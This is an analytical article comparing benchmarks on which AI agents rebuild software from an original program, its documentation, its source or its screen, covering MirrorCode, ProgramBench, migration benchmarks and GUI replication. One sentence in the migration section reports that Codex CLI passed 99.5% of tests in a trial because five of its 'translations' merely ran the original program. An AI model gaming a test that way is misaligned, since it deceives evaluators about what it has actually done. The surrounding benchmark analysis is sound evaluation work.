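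| | Paper | Leaderboard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages for the replica | All six for small and medium programs | Two per program, generally Go and Ada |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 billion, except on large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

The choice of programs probably makes the biggest difference. A model that always solves the ten small programs and four of the others would score 56% on the full set but only 27% on the leaderboard's fifteen programs. A newer model that scored 50% on the leaderboard might therefore look worse than Opus 4.7 did at release despite being much better.

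The other changes could raise or lower scores. Attempts on medium programs get ten times as many tokens as before, which should help a model that makes steady progress but runs out of budget. The seven-day limit hurts slow runs, and would have stopped the 19-day attempt just over a third of the way through. Half of the leaderboard's tasks generally require Ada, and models have seen much less Ada code than Go code. These effects will vary between models, so one score can't be converted into the other by adding or subtracting a fixed number.

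The leaderboard runs each of its 30 tasks three times and reports the average share of perfect runs, so a model that solves a program once in three attempts gets a third of the credit for it. The paper's count of 17 includes every program for which any model had at least one perfect run. This difference is another reason not to compare the two results directly.

Epoch AI keeps three programs private, two of which are among the leaderboard's fifteen. Developers could train future models on the 22 public programs, deliberately or by accident. A model that did well on the public programs but badly on the private ones would raise suspicion of such training. But the two private programs on the leaderboard are too few to confirm it, since a model might fail them because they are hard.

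### An easy kind of hard task?

One reader of The Epoch Brief argued in a comment that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little overall architecture, and that agents can write such functions one at a time because their training data is full of examples. The reader thought that agents given the original program, its manual and sample tests had an ideal setup, and that 56% was a poor result for so much computing.

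The description of the setup is accurate. Epoch AI wanted the tasks to be fair as well as difficult. The point about architecture fits some of the programs better than others. Many of gotree's 40 commands could be written separately once the agent has code for reading, storing and printing a tree. An interpreter such as pkl is harder to divide, because the parts that read the code, evaluate it and report errors must all handle the language consistently. Opus 4.7 still replicated pkl, so agents can do more than write independent functions.

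Even so, the agent never has to decide what the program should do, because it can always check the original. Developers of new software usually have no finished version to check, and much of their work is finding out what users want and choosing between reasonable alternatives. A perfect MirrorCode run is strong evidence that a model can build a program of that size from a complete specification, but very little evidence of how it would cope with a vague or wrong one.

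Failures are more informative when the budget is large, because the agent is less likely to have run out of money. They still don't prove that an agent can't rebuild the program, since a better scaffold or a less strict standard of matching might change the result. The scores also don't show how much the example tests help. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same programs without the examples and see which features they failed to discover on their own.

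## Benchmark runs with no tests shown and small budgets

In ProgramBench, the agent gets the executable and its documentation but no example tests, so it has to decide what to try and when its replica is finished. Yang, Lieret and colleagues released the benchmark in early May 2026. None of the nine models they tested then fully resolved any of the 200 tasks. On Vals AI's leaderboard in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had fully resolved 38 tasks and almost resolved 127.

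The launch runs are still worth examining because the researchers recorded what the agents did at each step, and because the zero result was hard to reconcile with MirrorCode, where some of the same models were rebuilding whole programs around the same time.

### The programs and the limits

The median reference program has 8,635 lines of code. The set includes small terminal utilities as well as the SQLite database engine, the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg. Almost all of the programs are written in Rust, Go, C or C++. Most are mature projects, with a median age of nearly eight years and a median of 22 contributors.

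The agent has a machine with 20 processor cores and 60 GB of memory, and the run ends after 1,000 steps or six hours if the agent hasn't submitted by then. The longest run had 1,978 commands, so a step seems to be one call to the model, which can contain several commands.

All nine models ran in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, at their makers' default settings. The researchers chose this scaffold because it does very little, so that differences in the scores would come from the models. A model might do better in a scaffold designed for long projects, but these scores don't measure how much better.

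### The launch results

Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 3% of the tasks (six programs) almost resolved, at an average cost of $3.81 per task. Claude Opus 4.6 had 2.5% almost resolved at $11.38 per task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 1.6% at $27.09. The other six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, had none. Of the 1,800 runs, only 207 passed at least 75% of their tests, although these were spread over 88 programs.

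Based on the average costs, all 1,800 runs together cost about $9,000, roughly three and a half times as much as the single longest run on MirrorCode. Each run cost about $5 on average.

Programs that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others. The models scored best on simple tools such as the file browser nnn and the search tool fzf, and worst on systems such as FFmpeg, PHP and the typesetting program Typst. In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), John Yang explained that FFmpeg handles so many audio and video formats that an agent must try it on a wide range of files. He said an agent's engineering skill makes no difference if it doesn't probe the program enough.

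Each model in *ProgramBench*'s launch table attempted each task only once, although a model's output varies from run to run. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (2026), a blog post, points out this weakness and reports that a DeepSeek model scored from 81% to 99% on repeated attempts at one program. A single launch score for one program therefore means little. Averages over 200 programs are steadier, but Opus 4.7 led Opus 4.6 by one almost-resolved task, and a second round could easily have reversed that. Chance is a poor explanation for the lack of any perfect score, because every program had nine attempts, for a total of 1,800.

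### How the agents worked

The researchers examined four of the models in detail. The function counts in the last column cover only replicas that passed at least 75% of their tests.

| Model | Average cost per task | Median commands per run | Share of the final code from the largest single edit (median) | Median functions, replica and original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $3.81 | 157 | 67% | 39 and 133 |
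| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $27.09 | 868 | 44% | 44 and 182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.51 | 92 | 53% | 10 and 63 |
| GPT 5.4 | $0.33 | 17 | 96% or 100% | 9 and 88 |

All four models spent more of their actions on writing code than on anything else, from 37.5% for Sonnet 4.6 to 48.7% for Opus 4.7. Probing, which means running or inspecting the reference program, came second, from 22.6% for Opus 4.7 to 34.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reading files accounted for another 13–16%.

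At those rates, a typical GPT 5.4 run of 17 commands would include only four to six that used the reference program. One command can try many inputs, so this count understates what the agent learned. But the median test suite has 770 tests, and the agent has to think of the behaviour each one checks without a hint.

GPT 5.4 wrote nearly the whole replica at once. The paper puts the median share of code written in a single edit at 96% in one place and 100% in another. In 39.5% of its runs, GPT 5.4 never modified an existing file, so it can hardly have corrected any mistakes in those runs. Sonnet 4.6 modified existing files an average of 18 times per run. Yang likewise said in the interview that Claude models alternate between probing a little and writing a little, whereas GPT models investigate first, draw up their own specification and then write the program in one go.

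Writing everything at once can work well if the agent has investigated thoroughly beforehand. GPT-5.5 worked in a similar way and was the first model to fully resolve a task. GPT 5.4 got poor results with this approach, but its runs were probably too short for a thorough investigation.

Agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of the runs. The six-hour limit stopped 34 runs, 29 by Opus 4.6 and five by Sonnet 4.6, and only one run reached 1,000 steps. Yang, Lieret and colleagues conclude that the limits did not artificially hold the models back. That seems right in that longer limits alone would have changed few runs, but agents kept submitting faulty replicas with most of their allowance unused. Runs with GPT 5.4, for example, averaged 16 model calls out of a possible 1,000.

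The agents could easily have checked more of their work by running their replica and the original on hundreds of inputs and comparing the results. But they had no failing tests to show that the work was unfinished, and most of them stopped early.

### The code they wrote

Among the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of their tests, the median replica had less than half as many lines as the median original. The replica was shorter than the original in 85% of those runs, and the exceptions were mostly small programs. The agents rarely divided the code into folders. Two-thirds of the replicas had a shallower folder structure than the original, and only 2% had a deeper one.

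The models wrote 10% to 29% as many functions as the human developers, and their functions were longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's functions averaged 42 lines, compared with 26 in the originals, and Sonnet 4.6's averaged 35, compared with 24. GPT 5.4's functions were only slightly longer than the originals, but it wrote very few.

There are possible explanations besides poor design and missing features. Half of the launch runs used a different language from the original, most often Python, which usually needs fewer lines than C for the same job. The agents also had no reason to organise the code for other people, since nobody was going to maintain it and the tests did not check its structure. The researchers may be right that the models are weak at designing software, but showing this would require asking the models for well-organised code and seeing whether they could produce it.

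Yang thinks the structure will matter more as scores rise. In the interview, Yang said it would be a meaningful achievement for a model to reach 80% on ProgramBench by putting everything into single Python files, but that people could ask for more.

### The first full solve

The score of zero fully resolved tasks lasted about a week. On 12 May 2026, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's two lead developers, announced that GPT-5.5 had fully resolved a task at its "high" and "xhigh" settings, which let the model reason for longer before it acts. The program was cmatrix, which fills a terminal with falling characters in the style of the film *The Matrix*. Yang called it one of the easiest of the 200 programs, based on its length and the number of other packages it depends on.

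According to SuanNi's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, the agent at the high setting read the documentation and then probed the program in ten rounds, trying more than forty combinations of options and noting the exit codes and error messages. It also found that the machine lacked a file needed for ncurses, the usual library for drawing on a terminal. It then wrote the whole replica in one C file, made five small corrections and submitted it.

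At the xhigh setting, GPT-5.5 followed its first probes with a 27-step series of tests of the original's command-line behaviour before writing the replica in a single Python file. Both versions passed every test. SuanNi reports the same cost ($3.17) and the same number of calls (34) for both runs, which may be a mistake, given how much the runs differed.

The failed attempts show how small the remaining errors were. At its default medium setting, GPT-5.5 spent $1.04 and made two notable mistakes:

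- By convention, a bare `--` on the command line means that no more options follow. The replica treated it as an unknown option, printed the help text and stopped.
- The program must keep checking for a key press without pausing the animation. The replica used a function that reports the end of the input whenever no key is waiting. It took this to mean that the keyboard had gone for good and stopped listening, which broke the screen-saver mode, where a key press should end the program.

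Claude Opus 4.7 at xhigh spent $10.74 and made 178 calls, but failed 19 tests because of two bugs. Its replica accepted colour names only in lower case, whereas the original also accepts capitals. The replica also returned exit code 1 for every error, which caused eight of the failures. The real cmatrix returns 1 if its graphics library fails to start but 0, the code for success, if the user asks for a colour that doesn't exist.

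The replica has to match the original's exit codes, though a programmer might well prefer Opus 4.7's, since a program that rejects its input shouldn't normally report success. Opus 4.7 could have discovered the original's behaviour by entering a nonsense colour and printing the exit code, and the other bug by entering a colour in capitals. It had the skill to write the right code in both cases but had not run these checks.

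None of these mistakes involves the falling characters. The animation is random, so most tests of it would give different results from run to run, and the benchmark's filter removes such tests. A perfect score on cmatrix is therefore good evidence that a rebuild handles options and errors correctly, but probably much weaker evidence that it looks right.

GPT-5.5 also did well on programs other than cmatrix. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists it on 13 May as having almost resolved 27 programs, or 13.5% of the tasks, at the xhigh setting. Opus 4.7 had almost resolved six at launch, though at its default setting. Lieret reported that GPT-5.5 was significantly better on every measure when both models ran at xhigh.

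### Why Claude Fable 5's score misled

In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, which are programs that screen requests for dangerous subjects such as cyberattacks. Anthropic said at the launch that the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer some requests instead.

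Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no ProgramBench score for Fable 5, because rebuilding the behaviour of a compiled program falls into a category that the cybersecurity classifiers block. Attackers also study compiled programs whose source code they lack, although ProgramBench's agents were working on harmless tools like cmatrix.

Outside evaluators then had to choose how to score a refusal. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, most of them used the model through its programming interface, where a blocked request produced no answer. They could count that as a failure or switch on a fallback that sent the request to Opus 4.8. Vals AI ran its tests with the fallback on and published a second set of scores that counted refusals as failures. A chart in the article shows a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench.

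Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* presents it as a paradox that Fable 5 came top of the ranking after refusing all 200 tasks, which should have given it a score of zero. The ranking probably counted answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. If so, the score listed for Fable 5 was earned entirely by Opus 4.8.

The score was too high for anyone using Fable 5 without the fallback, who would have got nothing. It was also too low as a measure of the underlying model. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but none of the relevant safeguards, it passed 84–93% of the tests, compared with 79–88% for Opus 4.8. Anyone comparing Opus 4.8's score with the one attributed to Fable 5 would have concluded that the new model was no better at replication, when it was about five percentage points ahead. Any later ProgramBench score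 for a Fable model, including the one from November, is easier to interpret if the evaluator also reports how many tasks fell back.

### Why ProgramBench and MirrorCode seemed to disagree

On 10 April 2026, Epoch AI and METR published the first MirrorCode results, describing them as "evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". Less than a month later, ProgramBench reported several scores of zero. The full MirrorCode results followed in June, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56%.

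A difference between models can't be the reason, because Opus 4.7 took both tests. GPT-5.5 also took both, scoring 44% on MirrorCode and 0.5% on ProgramBench, where its one success was cmatrix. These are the main differences between the two:

| | ProgramBench at launch | MirrorCode paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7, fully resolved | 0% | 56% |
| Reference programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two-thirds |
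| Limits on one attempt | 1,000 steps and 6 hours | 1 billion tokens on most programs, no time limit |
| Opus 4.7's spending | $3.81 on average | $251 on gotree |
| Origin of the tests | Mostly an agent that had read the source code | The original projects, real-world data and a language model's help |
| Language of the replica | The agent chooses | The evaluator chooses |
| What counts as a match | Whatever each test checks | Exactly the same text output |

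The last two differences should have made ProgramBench the easier benchmark, because agents could use any language and many tests checked only for certain words in the output. Something else must have outweighed these advantages.

Part of the contrast came from how the two benchmarks reported results. MirrorCode's best-known success, gotree, failed one of its 2,001 tests, so ProgramBench would have listed it as almost resolved and scored it zero in the main column. But MirrorCode's 56% counts only perfect replicas, so the results would still differ widely if both had been reported the same way.

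**Program size.** Size is not the main reason agents failed on ProgramBench. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree almost perfectly, and gotree has about 16,000 lines, nearly twice ProgramBench's median. More than half of ProgramBench's programs are therefore shorter than gotree, yet no model fully resolved even the shortest of them. Line counts are a crude measure of difficulty, as the MirrorCode program qsv_select shows, but they are good enough to support this conclusion. Size may still explain why the largest programs on both benchmarks went unsolved. It is no surprise, for example, that agents failed to rebuild FFmpeg for a few dollars.

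The gotree run cost 66 times as much as Opus 4.7's average ProgramBench run and lasted 14 hours, so ProgramBench would have cut it off before it was half finished. But the limits mattered little in the launch runs, according to the researchers' own data. The difference was in how much of the allowance the agents chose to use.

It is less certain whether they would have scored higher by using more. Sonnet 4.6 spent seven times as much as Opus 4.7 and did worse, so higher spending clearly wasn't enough by itself. On cmatrix, GPT-5.5 failed at the medium setting and succeeded at the two higher ones, which is consistent with more effort helping. But those were single runs on one easy program, and the DeepSeek scores for repeated attempts show how much luck can matter.

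Anthropic has broader evidence from runs of one to five "episodes", each with up to a million tokens. Across these runs, Mythos 5 passed 84–93% of tests and Opus 4.8 passed 79–88%. If the higher figures come from the longer runs, as seems likely, the extra work raised both models' scores by about nine percentage points. That would be a large gain at this level, because it would remove more than half of Mythos 5's failures. But these models were newer than the ones at launch, and the share of tests passed doesn't show how many programs ended up passing every test.

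An agent on MirrorCode can run the example tests at any time, and a failing test shows that the program isn't finished. An agent on ProgramBench has no such signal, which could explain both the early stopping and the low scores. This is probably the most important difference between the benchmarks.

Opus 4.7's attempt at cmatrix shows how example tests might help. The wrong exit code made eight tests fail. If the agent had seen a random two-thirds of the tests, as on MirrorCode, the chance that all eight were hidden would have been 0.34⁸, or about 1 in 5,600. It would almost certainly have seen the bug, which needed only a few lines to fix. It would have seen the colour bug too, since that seems to have caused the other eleven failures. With example tests, Opus 4.7 might well have fully resolved cmatrix before GPT-5.5 did.

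This is still conjecture, because neither team's launch results compared the same agents on the same programs with and without example tests. One program can't show how often a visible test would have made a failed run succeed, and agents may have failed the harder tasks for reasons that no example would fix.

**Origin of the tests.** ProgramBench's tests probably check more obscure behaviour than MirrorCode's, and the agent sees none of them in advance. ProgramBench's scores of zero might therefore come from tests that no agent could reasonably have passed.

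When Anthropic ran the 200 reference programs through their own test suites, 34 scored below 90%, so even a perfect copy of one of those programs would have failed on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic dropped the 34 from its results as unreliable. Egashira and colleagues applied different criteria and kept 165 programs, almost the same number as Anthropic's 166. The problem may have been smaller at launch, because Yang, Lieret and colleagues had already removed tests that the original programs failed on the team's machines.

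Later scores limit how much unfair tests can explain. Claude Fable 5.2 has fully resolved 38 of the tasks, so an agent can pass the tests for those programs without seeing them, and the models of May 2026 failed them for other reasons. For the remaining 162, a failure could still be the fault of the agent, the tests or both. Because 127 tasks are now at least almost resolved, many replicas fail only a small share of their tests, and someone could check those failed tests one by one to see which are fair.

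## Replication from source code, and of programs with a screen

ProgramBench and MirrorCode require an agent to find out what a program does, decide how to organise the new one, and write code that works. A low score doesn't show which of these tasks went wrong. Some other benchmarks give the agent the original source code, so it has much less to find out. Others show it only a screen, where even a simple rule may take many clicks to discover.

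### Rewriting a program with its source at hand

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) had agents translate 21 open-source projects into a different programming language. The projects range from a 14-line web service to qalculate, a 211,000-line calculator. The agent gets the complete source code, an empty folder, and the commands that will build and run its translation.

As on ProgramBench, unit tests written for the original can't run on the new version. Translating them would be risky, since Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* that agents do this unreliably. Li and colleagues kept only tests that interact with the program through commands or web requests, so the same test can check a program in any language. The agents never see these 11,616 tests, and the original program must pass all of them. For large migrations,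 Anthropic likewise recommends checking that the original code passes the tests, and also that deliberately broken code fails them.

The experiment, from February 2026, used two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each ran in its developer's own scaffold (Claude Code or Codex CLI) and in an open-source one, OpenCode. The average pass rate was 91.3% for projects under 10,000 lines, 66.9% for medium ones, and 15.3% for those above 50,000 lines. The first figure covers only three projects, and almost all of the missing 8.7 points come from one run that scored zero. The averages also hide large differences between agents, as these pass rates (in per cent) show:

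| Project | Lines | Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | Codex CLI, GPT-5.2 | OpenCode, Opus 4.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| charcoal-cli (Git tool) | 15,800 | 1.5 | 81.4 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| jmespath (query language) | 19,300 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| ledger (accounting) | 50,000 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| jq (data processor) | 147,000 | 47.9 | 4.7 | 50.9 | 4.0 |
| uncrustify (code formatter) | 162,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
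| All 21 projects | 1.6 million | 48.2 | 30.4 | 42.0 | 43.0 |

Agents did badly on large projects even though the source contains nearly every rule they need. Li and colleagues think the agents couldn't keep a coherent picture of how thousands of files depend on one another. Their data also support a simpler explanation, that the agents stopped early. Runs could last four hours, but the average for each set-up was between 16 and 39 minutes. Codex CLI wrote 1,059 lines to replace the 122,000 lines of hugo, a website generator. For the task manager taskwarrior, agents typically wrote 10 to 12 of more than 52 commands. Agents on ProgramBench also stopped early, but they might not have known what was missing, whereas the agents working from source had the list of commands in the code.

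Some translations scored low because of a single mistake. OpenCode with Opus 4.5 translated tokei, which counts lines of code, into 3,241 lines of Go, but the counts were off by one and 96% of the tests failed. Its translation of charcoal-cli scored 0.5% because one piece of invalid Python stopped the whole program from loading. Running the finished program once would have exposed that error, so the score reflects poor checking more than poor translation.

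Differences between languages also make translation harder. Hugo's page templates use a notation that comes with Go and that no Rust library fully supports, so the agent has to rebuild the support for it without finding that code in hugo itself. The best translation of hugo passed 46% of the tests. Gitleaks, which searches code for passwords left in by accident, relies on text patterns that Go and Rust interpret differently. Li and colleagues describe this as a genuine barrier, and the GPT-5.2 translations passed under 6% of the tests. But both Opus 4.5 translations passed more than 90%, so an agent can overcome it.

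Having the source also makes cheating easier. In a ten-project trial run before the instructions banned shortcuts, Codex CLI passed 99.5% of the tests, but five of its "translations" just ran the original program.

### Newer migration results

The models in that experiment are now old. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) is a similar benchmark in which the agent must translate 30 command-line programs into four other languages each, and ten programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Java. On 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led, passing an average of 69.8% of the hidden tests, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (68.2%) and GPT-6 Astra (67.7%). Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.9%. Vals AI doesn't break the scores down by program size, so we can't tell whether they still fall steeply above 50,000 lines. It has since replaced this version with one that has revised tests.

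According to Vals AI, Claude Fable 5 was the only model whose translations passed every test on any of the 120 command-line tasks, and it did so on six. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half the tests on 89 tasks, compared with Fable 5's 73, but did not pass every test on any of them.

GPT-6 Astra averaged about 85% on ProgramBench in November, where it could not see the source, and 68% here, where it could. So a translation benchmark isn't necessarily easier. The scores don't show that having the source is a hindrance, though, because the programs and tests differ, ProgramBench lets the agent choose its language, and Vals AI gives zero to any submission that its checker identifies as a wrapper or a copy.

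*SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) covers 20 migrations of whole projects. It first checks that the migration took place, because an agent can preserve a program's behaviour by leaving the old code in place. Of the 340 runs that passed this check, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed tests, but only 26% passed them all. Six other agents then write new tests to look for remaining differences in behaviour, much as a reader of *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* had proposed. Agents scored 31.4 when replacing a project's build tools and 5.6 when rewriting it in another language.

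Translation benchmarks mostly test whether an agent can write a large amount of correct code and check it. They are a weaker test of design, because the agent can keep how the original program is divided into parts. Vals AI has reviewers rate readability, documentation, file structure and use of the language separately, and the models that pass the most tests don't always get the best ratings.

### Copying a game from its screen

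An agent that sees only a screen has to work out the rules by trying things. *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 25 puzzle and board games that run in a web browser, each at five levels of difficulty. The easiest level has only the basic rules. The fourth adds a new mechanism, such as a lock that needs a key, and the fifth adds conditions such as a limit on moves.

The agent sends an action, such as a click at a certain point, a key press or a reset. A separate server carries it out in the game and makes a screenshot available. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, the agent might push a box against a wall, or try to push two at once, and see what moves. It may have to solve the puzzle to find out what happens after a win. Within two hours it must deliver a playable web page and a written list of the rules.

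Two language models, one assessing and the other reviewing, compare this work with a reference list of rules and with screenshots of the original. They score how many of the rules the agent wrote down, how many its code implements, and how closely the replica resembles the original. The overall score is the average of these three scores. All the models below ran in Claude Code, and the scores are percentages.

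| Model | Rules written down | Rules implemented | Appearance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.2 | 67.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6 | 39.4 | 62.8 | 43.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0 | 22.6 | 45.0 | 27.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 13.6 | 31.3 | 17.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 1.1 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 4.0 |

Every model copied the appearance better than the rules, probably because one screenshot shows the board but not what happens when a player makes an illegal move. The written list is meant to show what the agent learned, but every model implemented more rules than it wrote down, so the list score partly measures how thoroughly the agent wrote up its findings.

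The judge for the second score reads the replica's code without playing the game, so it could miss a bug that appears only after a particular series of moves. Qiao and colleagues class 88% of Opus 4.8's replicas as "faithful", but a replica can qualify with an average of only 50% on the two rule scores. Many of the games are also familiar, such as Connect Four and Reversi. A model that recognises the board can reproduce most of the rules without discovering them, so these games test discovery less well than unknown games would.

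The weaker models mostly failed before they had written any code for the replica. The most common mistake was writing scripts to decode the screenshot pixel by pixel instead of looking at the image. This accounted for 36 of the 60 DeepSeek-Flash failures that the researchers traced, and 23 of Grok 4.5's 52. Such failures may reflect how well a model handles images in Claude Code more than how well it infers rules. Taking more screenshots didn't guarantee a better result. Grok 4.5 took an average of 74 per game, and Opus 4.8 took 23.

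### Desktop and phone applications

Alibaba Token Hub's *RecreationWorld* (2026) extends the task to ordinary applications. Its benchmark has 250, with 50 each for Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. Hidden tests operate the replica and read its text and buttons through the accessibility features that screen readers use, and a language model judges screenshots. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 58.1%, but it passed all the non-visual tests on only seven applications (2.8%).

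Agents again copied what a program displayed more reliably than how it responded to the user. On the web tasks, scores for fixed content were 28 to 37 percentage points higher than scores for interactions. In one replica of a photo-collage program, clicking Undo after rotating a photo restored the arrangement of the photos but left that one rotated, a fault that a screenshot taken at the start would not show.

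The four models that the researchers studied in detail restarted and inspected the replica after their last code change in only 24% to 48% of runs, so they often submitted a version they had never looked at.

### Web services and commercial products

A web service such as Trello, where people organise tasks on boards, keeps most of its data and rules on a server. In *ProgramDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild twelve web applications, including imitations of Trello, Jira and the Amazon Web Services control panel. The agents could use a working copy of each application and had a short description of what it could do, but could not see its source code. The tests replay recorded actions in the replica, such as creating a board, adding a card and editing it. GPT-6 Astra got 49.2% of these multi-step workflows right, Claude Opus 5 got 28.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 21.1%. Astra's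 scores ranged from 82% on an email application to 6% on Baserow, where users design their own database tables.

Kim and colleagues used Astra to sort the 977 failures on single behaviours. Exploration was the largest problem, as the agent had never seen the behaviour in the original in 59.2% of the failures. In another 27.9%, it had seen the behaviour but its version produced the wrong result or led to the wrong page. In 1.8%, it had seen the behaviour but left it out.

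A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers removed features from a working application and gave the agent the remaining code and a description of what was missing. Astra always restored a single missing feature, but succeeded on only 64% of tasks with eight missing features that depended on each other. Across the models, the number of times an agent looked at the original fell from about 35 per feature to eight as more features were removed.

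*SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on real commercial products. Its benchmark has 28 live websites, including Notion, Reddit, Spotify and Google Maps, and 26 Android apps. The agent sees only the screen, not the page's code. Kimi K3 came first, scoring 0.530 out of 1 and fully reproducing 22.9% of the required functions. These figures cover 16 of the websites and all 26 apps, with one attempt at each. GPT-6 Astra was the judge and was not tested, so the results don't show what the strongest models can do.

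The ranking is almost the reverse of GameReplica's. Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model took the top two places, and Opus 4.8 came last with a score of 0.277. The scaffolds may explain part of this, because Kimi and DeepSeek now ran in their own developers' software instead of Claude Code. Opus 4.8 also explored less, averaging 59 steps per application against Kimi's 134, and rarely revised its work. Neither ranking reliably shows which model copies software best.

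Xu and colleagues left out payments, live data, features that involve several users, AI-generated content and connections to other services. Each website has about 15 such exclusions and about 30 scored functions. A high score for a Spotify replica would therefore mean that the agent had rebuilt a music player with made-up content, not a streaming service. None of these benchmarks provides evidence that an agent can copy a whole commercial service, including the parts that handle money or many simultaneous users. They also include no closed-source desktop programs, since RecreationWorld's desktop applications are all open source.

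### Why closed services are hard to score

A live website's content depends partly on data that neither the agent nor the evaluator can see. Two Spotify users may get different recommendations because they have listened to different music, so there is no single correct page to compare with. Even simple edits can appear to work when they don't, as in one ProgramDistill replica that accepted changes to a report's title but never saved them. To catch such faults, Xu and colleagues require evidence from before the change, after it, and after the page has reloaded.

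User accounts add a further difficulty, because the original and the copy need the same users with the same history. *RecreationWorld* excludes applications that depend on a login or a remote service. In *WebHarbor* (2026), agents clone websites for other agents to practise on, and the cloning agent invents users and fills the database with realistic histories. This makes the clone usable, but testing with invented data can't establish whether the clone would handle the real site's users correctly.

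The original also has to stay the same between tests. Kim and colleagues reset their applications to a fixed state and use one artificial clock for the database, the server and the browser, so that a task due tomorrow is still due tomorrow when the test runs again. Outsiders can't control Reddit this way, so a replica that was right last week may no longer match if a post disappears or the company redesigns a page.

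Grading a replica of a program with a screen requires a judgement of whether two screens are similar enough, because almost any replica would fail a test that required every pixel to match. In SWE-Recreation, the AI judge gives full credit for a working function, half for a partial one and a quarter for a placeholder, so an application made entirely of placeholders would score 0.25. Four human experts agreed with more than 95% of the judgements they reviewed, but they reviewed only 20 samples from a study with 5,555 grades. A replica that looks right can also have serious faults. One Android battery app in RecreationWorld scored 100% on the visual tests but 55% on the tests of what it did.

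## Experiments that change the workflow or the training

A benchmark score depends on the model, the scaffold, the budget and the tests. To find out what limits an agent, researchers have to hold most of these fixed and change one. Several groups did this on ProgramBench in the second half of 2026. Some kept the model and made it work in a different order, while others kept the scaffold and trained the model on replication tasks. Their models fully resolved at most one or two of the 200 programs, so the groups mainly report the average share of tests passed.

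### Writing the specification first

In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents do badly partly because they investigate and write code at the same time. One of their examples is gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates and has a large library of built-in functions. GPT-5.5 found the full list of function groups on its fourth turn. But it never mentioned six of them again and left them out of its replica, which failed 126 tests as a result.

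SpecFirst splits the job between two agents that use the same model. The first only investigates. It reads the documentation, runs the reference program and writes its findings into a file with six headings, including output format, error patterns and edge cases. For `cal`, the missing days of September 1752 would go under edge cases. The second agent starts a new session with this file and writes the replica, and it can still run the reference program if the file leaves something unclear. The researchers compared this with a single agent in the same scaffold.

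| Model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, SpecFirst | Average cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | $2.56 → $3.79 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | $2.03 → $3.17 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 59.0% | 65.1% | $2.54 → $5.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | $0.35 → $0.53 |

The paper describes these gains as 6.9% to 21.3%, but those are relative figures. In percentage points, the gains range from 2.7 to 7.2.

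The SpecFirst runs also cost 48% to 130% more, so the improvement might come from the extra work rather than the specification. Chen and colleagues argue that a larger budget would not have helped the single agents, because they always stopped before running out, as nearly all agents did in ProgramBench's launch runs. But a fairer control would spend the same extra money differently, such as on a second session that checks the finished replica against the original.

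The file does seem to help with investigation. With SpecFirst, the agents' commands ran 58% to 60% of the reference program's code, compared with 49% to 55% without it. But when the researchers traced 50 failed tests to their causes, they found that in 52% of them the specification was correct and the code didn't follow it. In another 40%, the specification was missing, wrong or too vague, and the remaining 8% came from the test environment. If this small sample is typical, about half of the failures would remain even with a perfect specification.

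### Repeated review

Program-Agent, the workflow that Yang, Bao and colleagues published with ProgramGym in October 2026, goes further by sending the agent back to check its work. It runs on top of Claude Code and starts a new session for each stage:

- **Analysis.** The agent studies the documentation and the reference program and records what it finds. The workflow then freezes this record so that later sessions can't change it.
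- **Implementation.** The agent writes the replica from the record. It can't run the reference program at this stage, because the researchers feared it would go on probing instead of finishing the code.
- **Review.** The agent runs both programs, compares them and lists the differences for the next round of implementation. It isn't allowed to edit the code.

After each round of implementation, the workflow compiles a clean copy of the code. If compilation fails, the agent tries again in a new session, and if that also fails, the workflow goes back to the last version that compiled. This prevents a late edit that breaks the build from ruining a working replica. The standard setting is five implementation rounds with four reviews between them.

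With this workflow, Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters, passed 55.71% of the tests, up from 34.87% in an ordinary Claude Code session. It also wrote fewer output tokens, so the gain didn't come from writing more. The researchers don't give the same comparison for input tokens.

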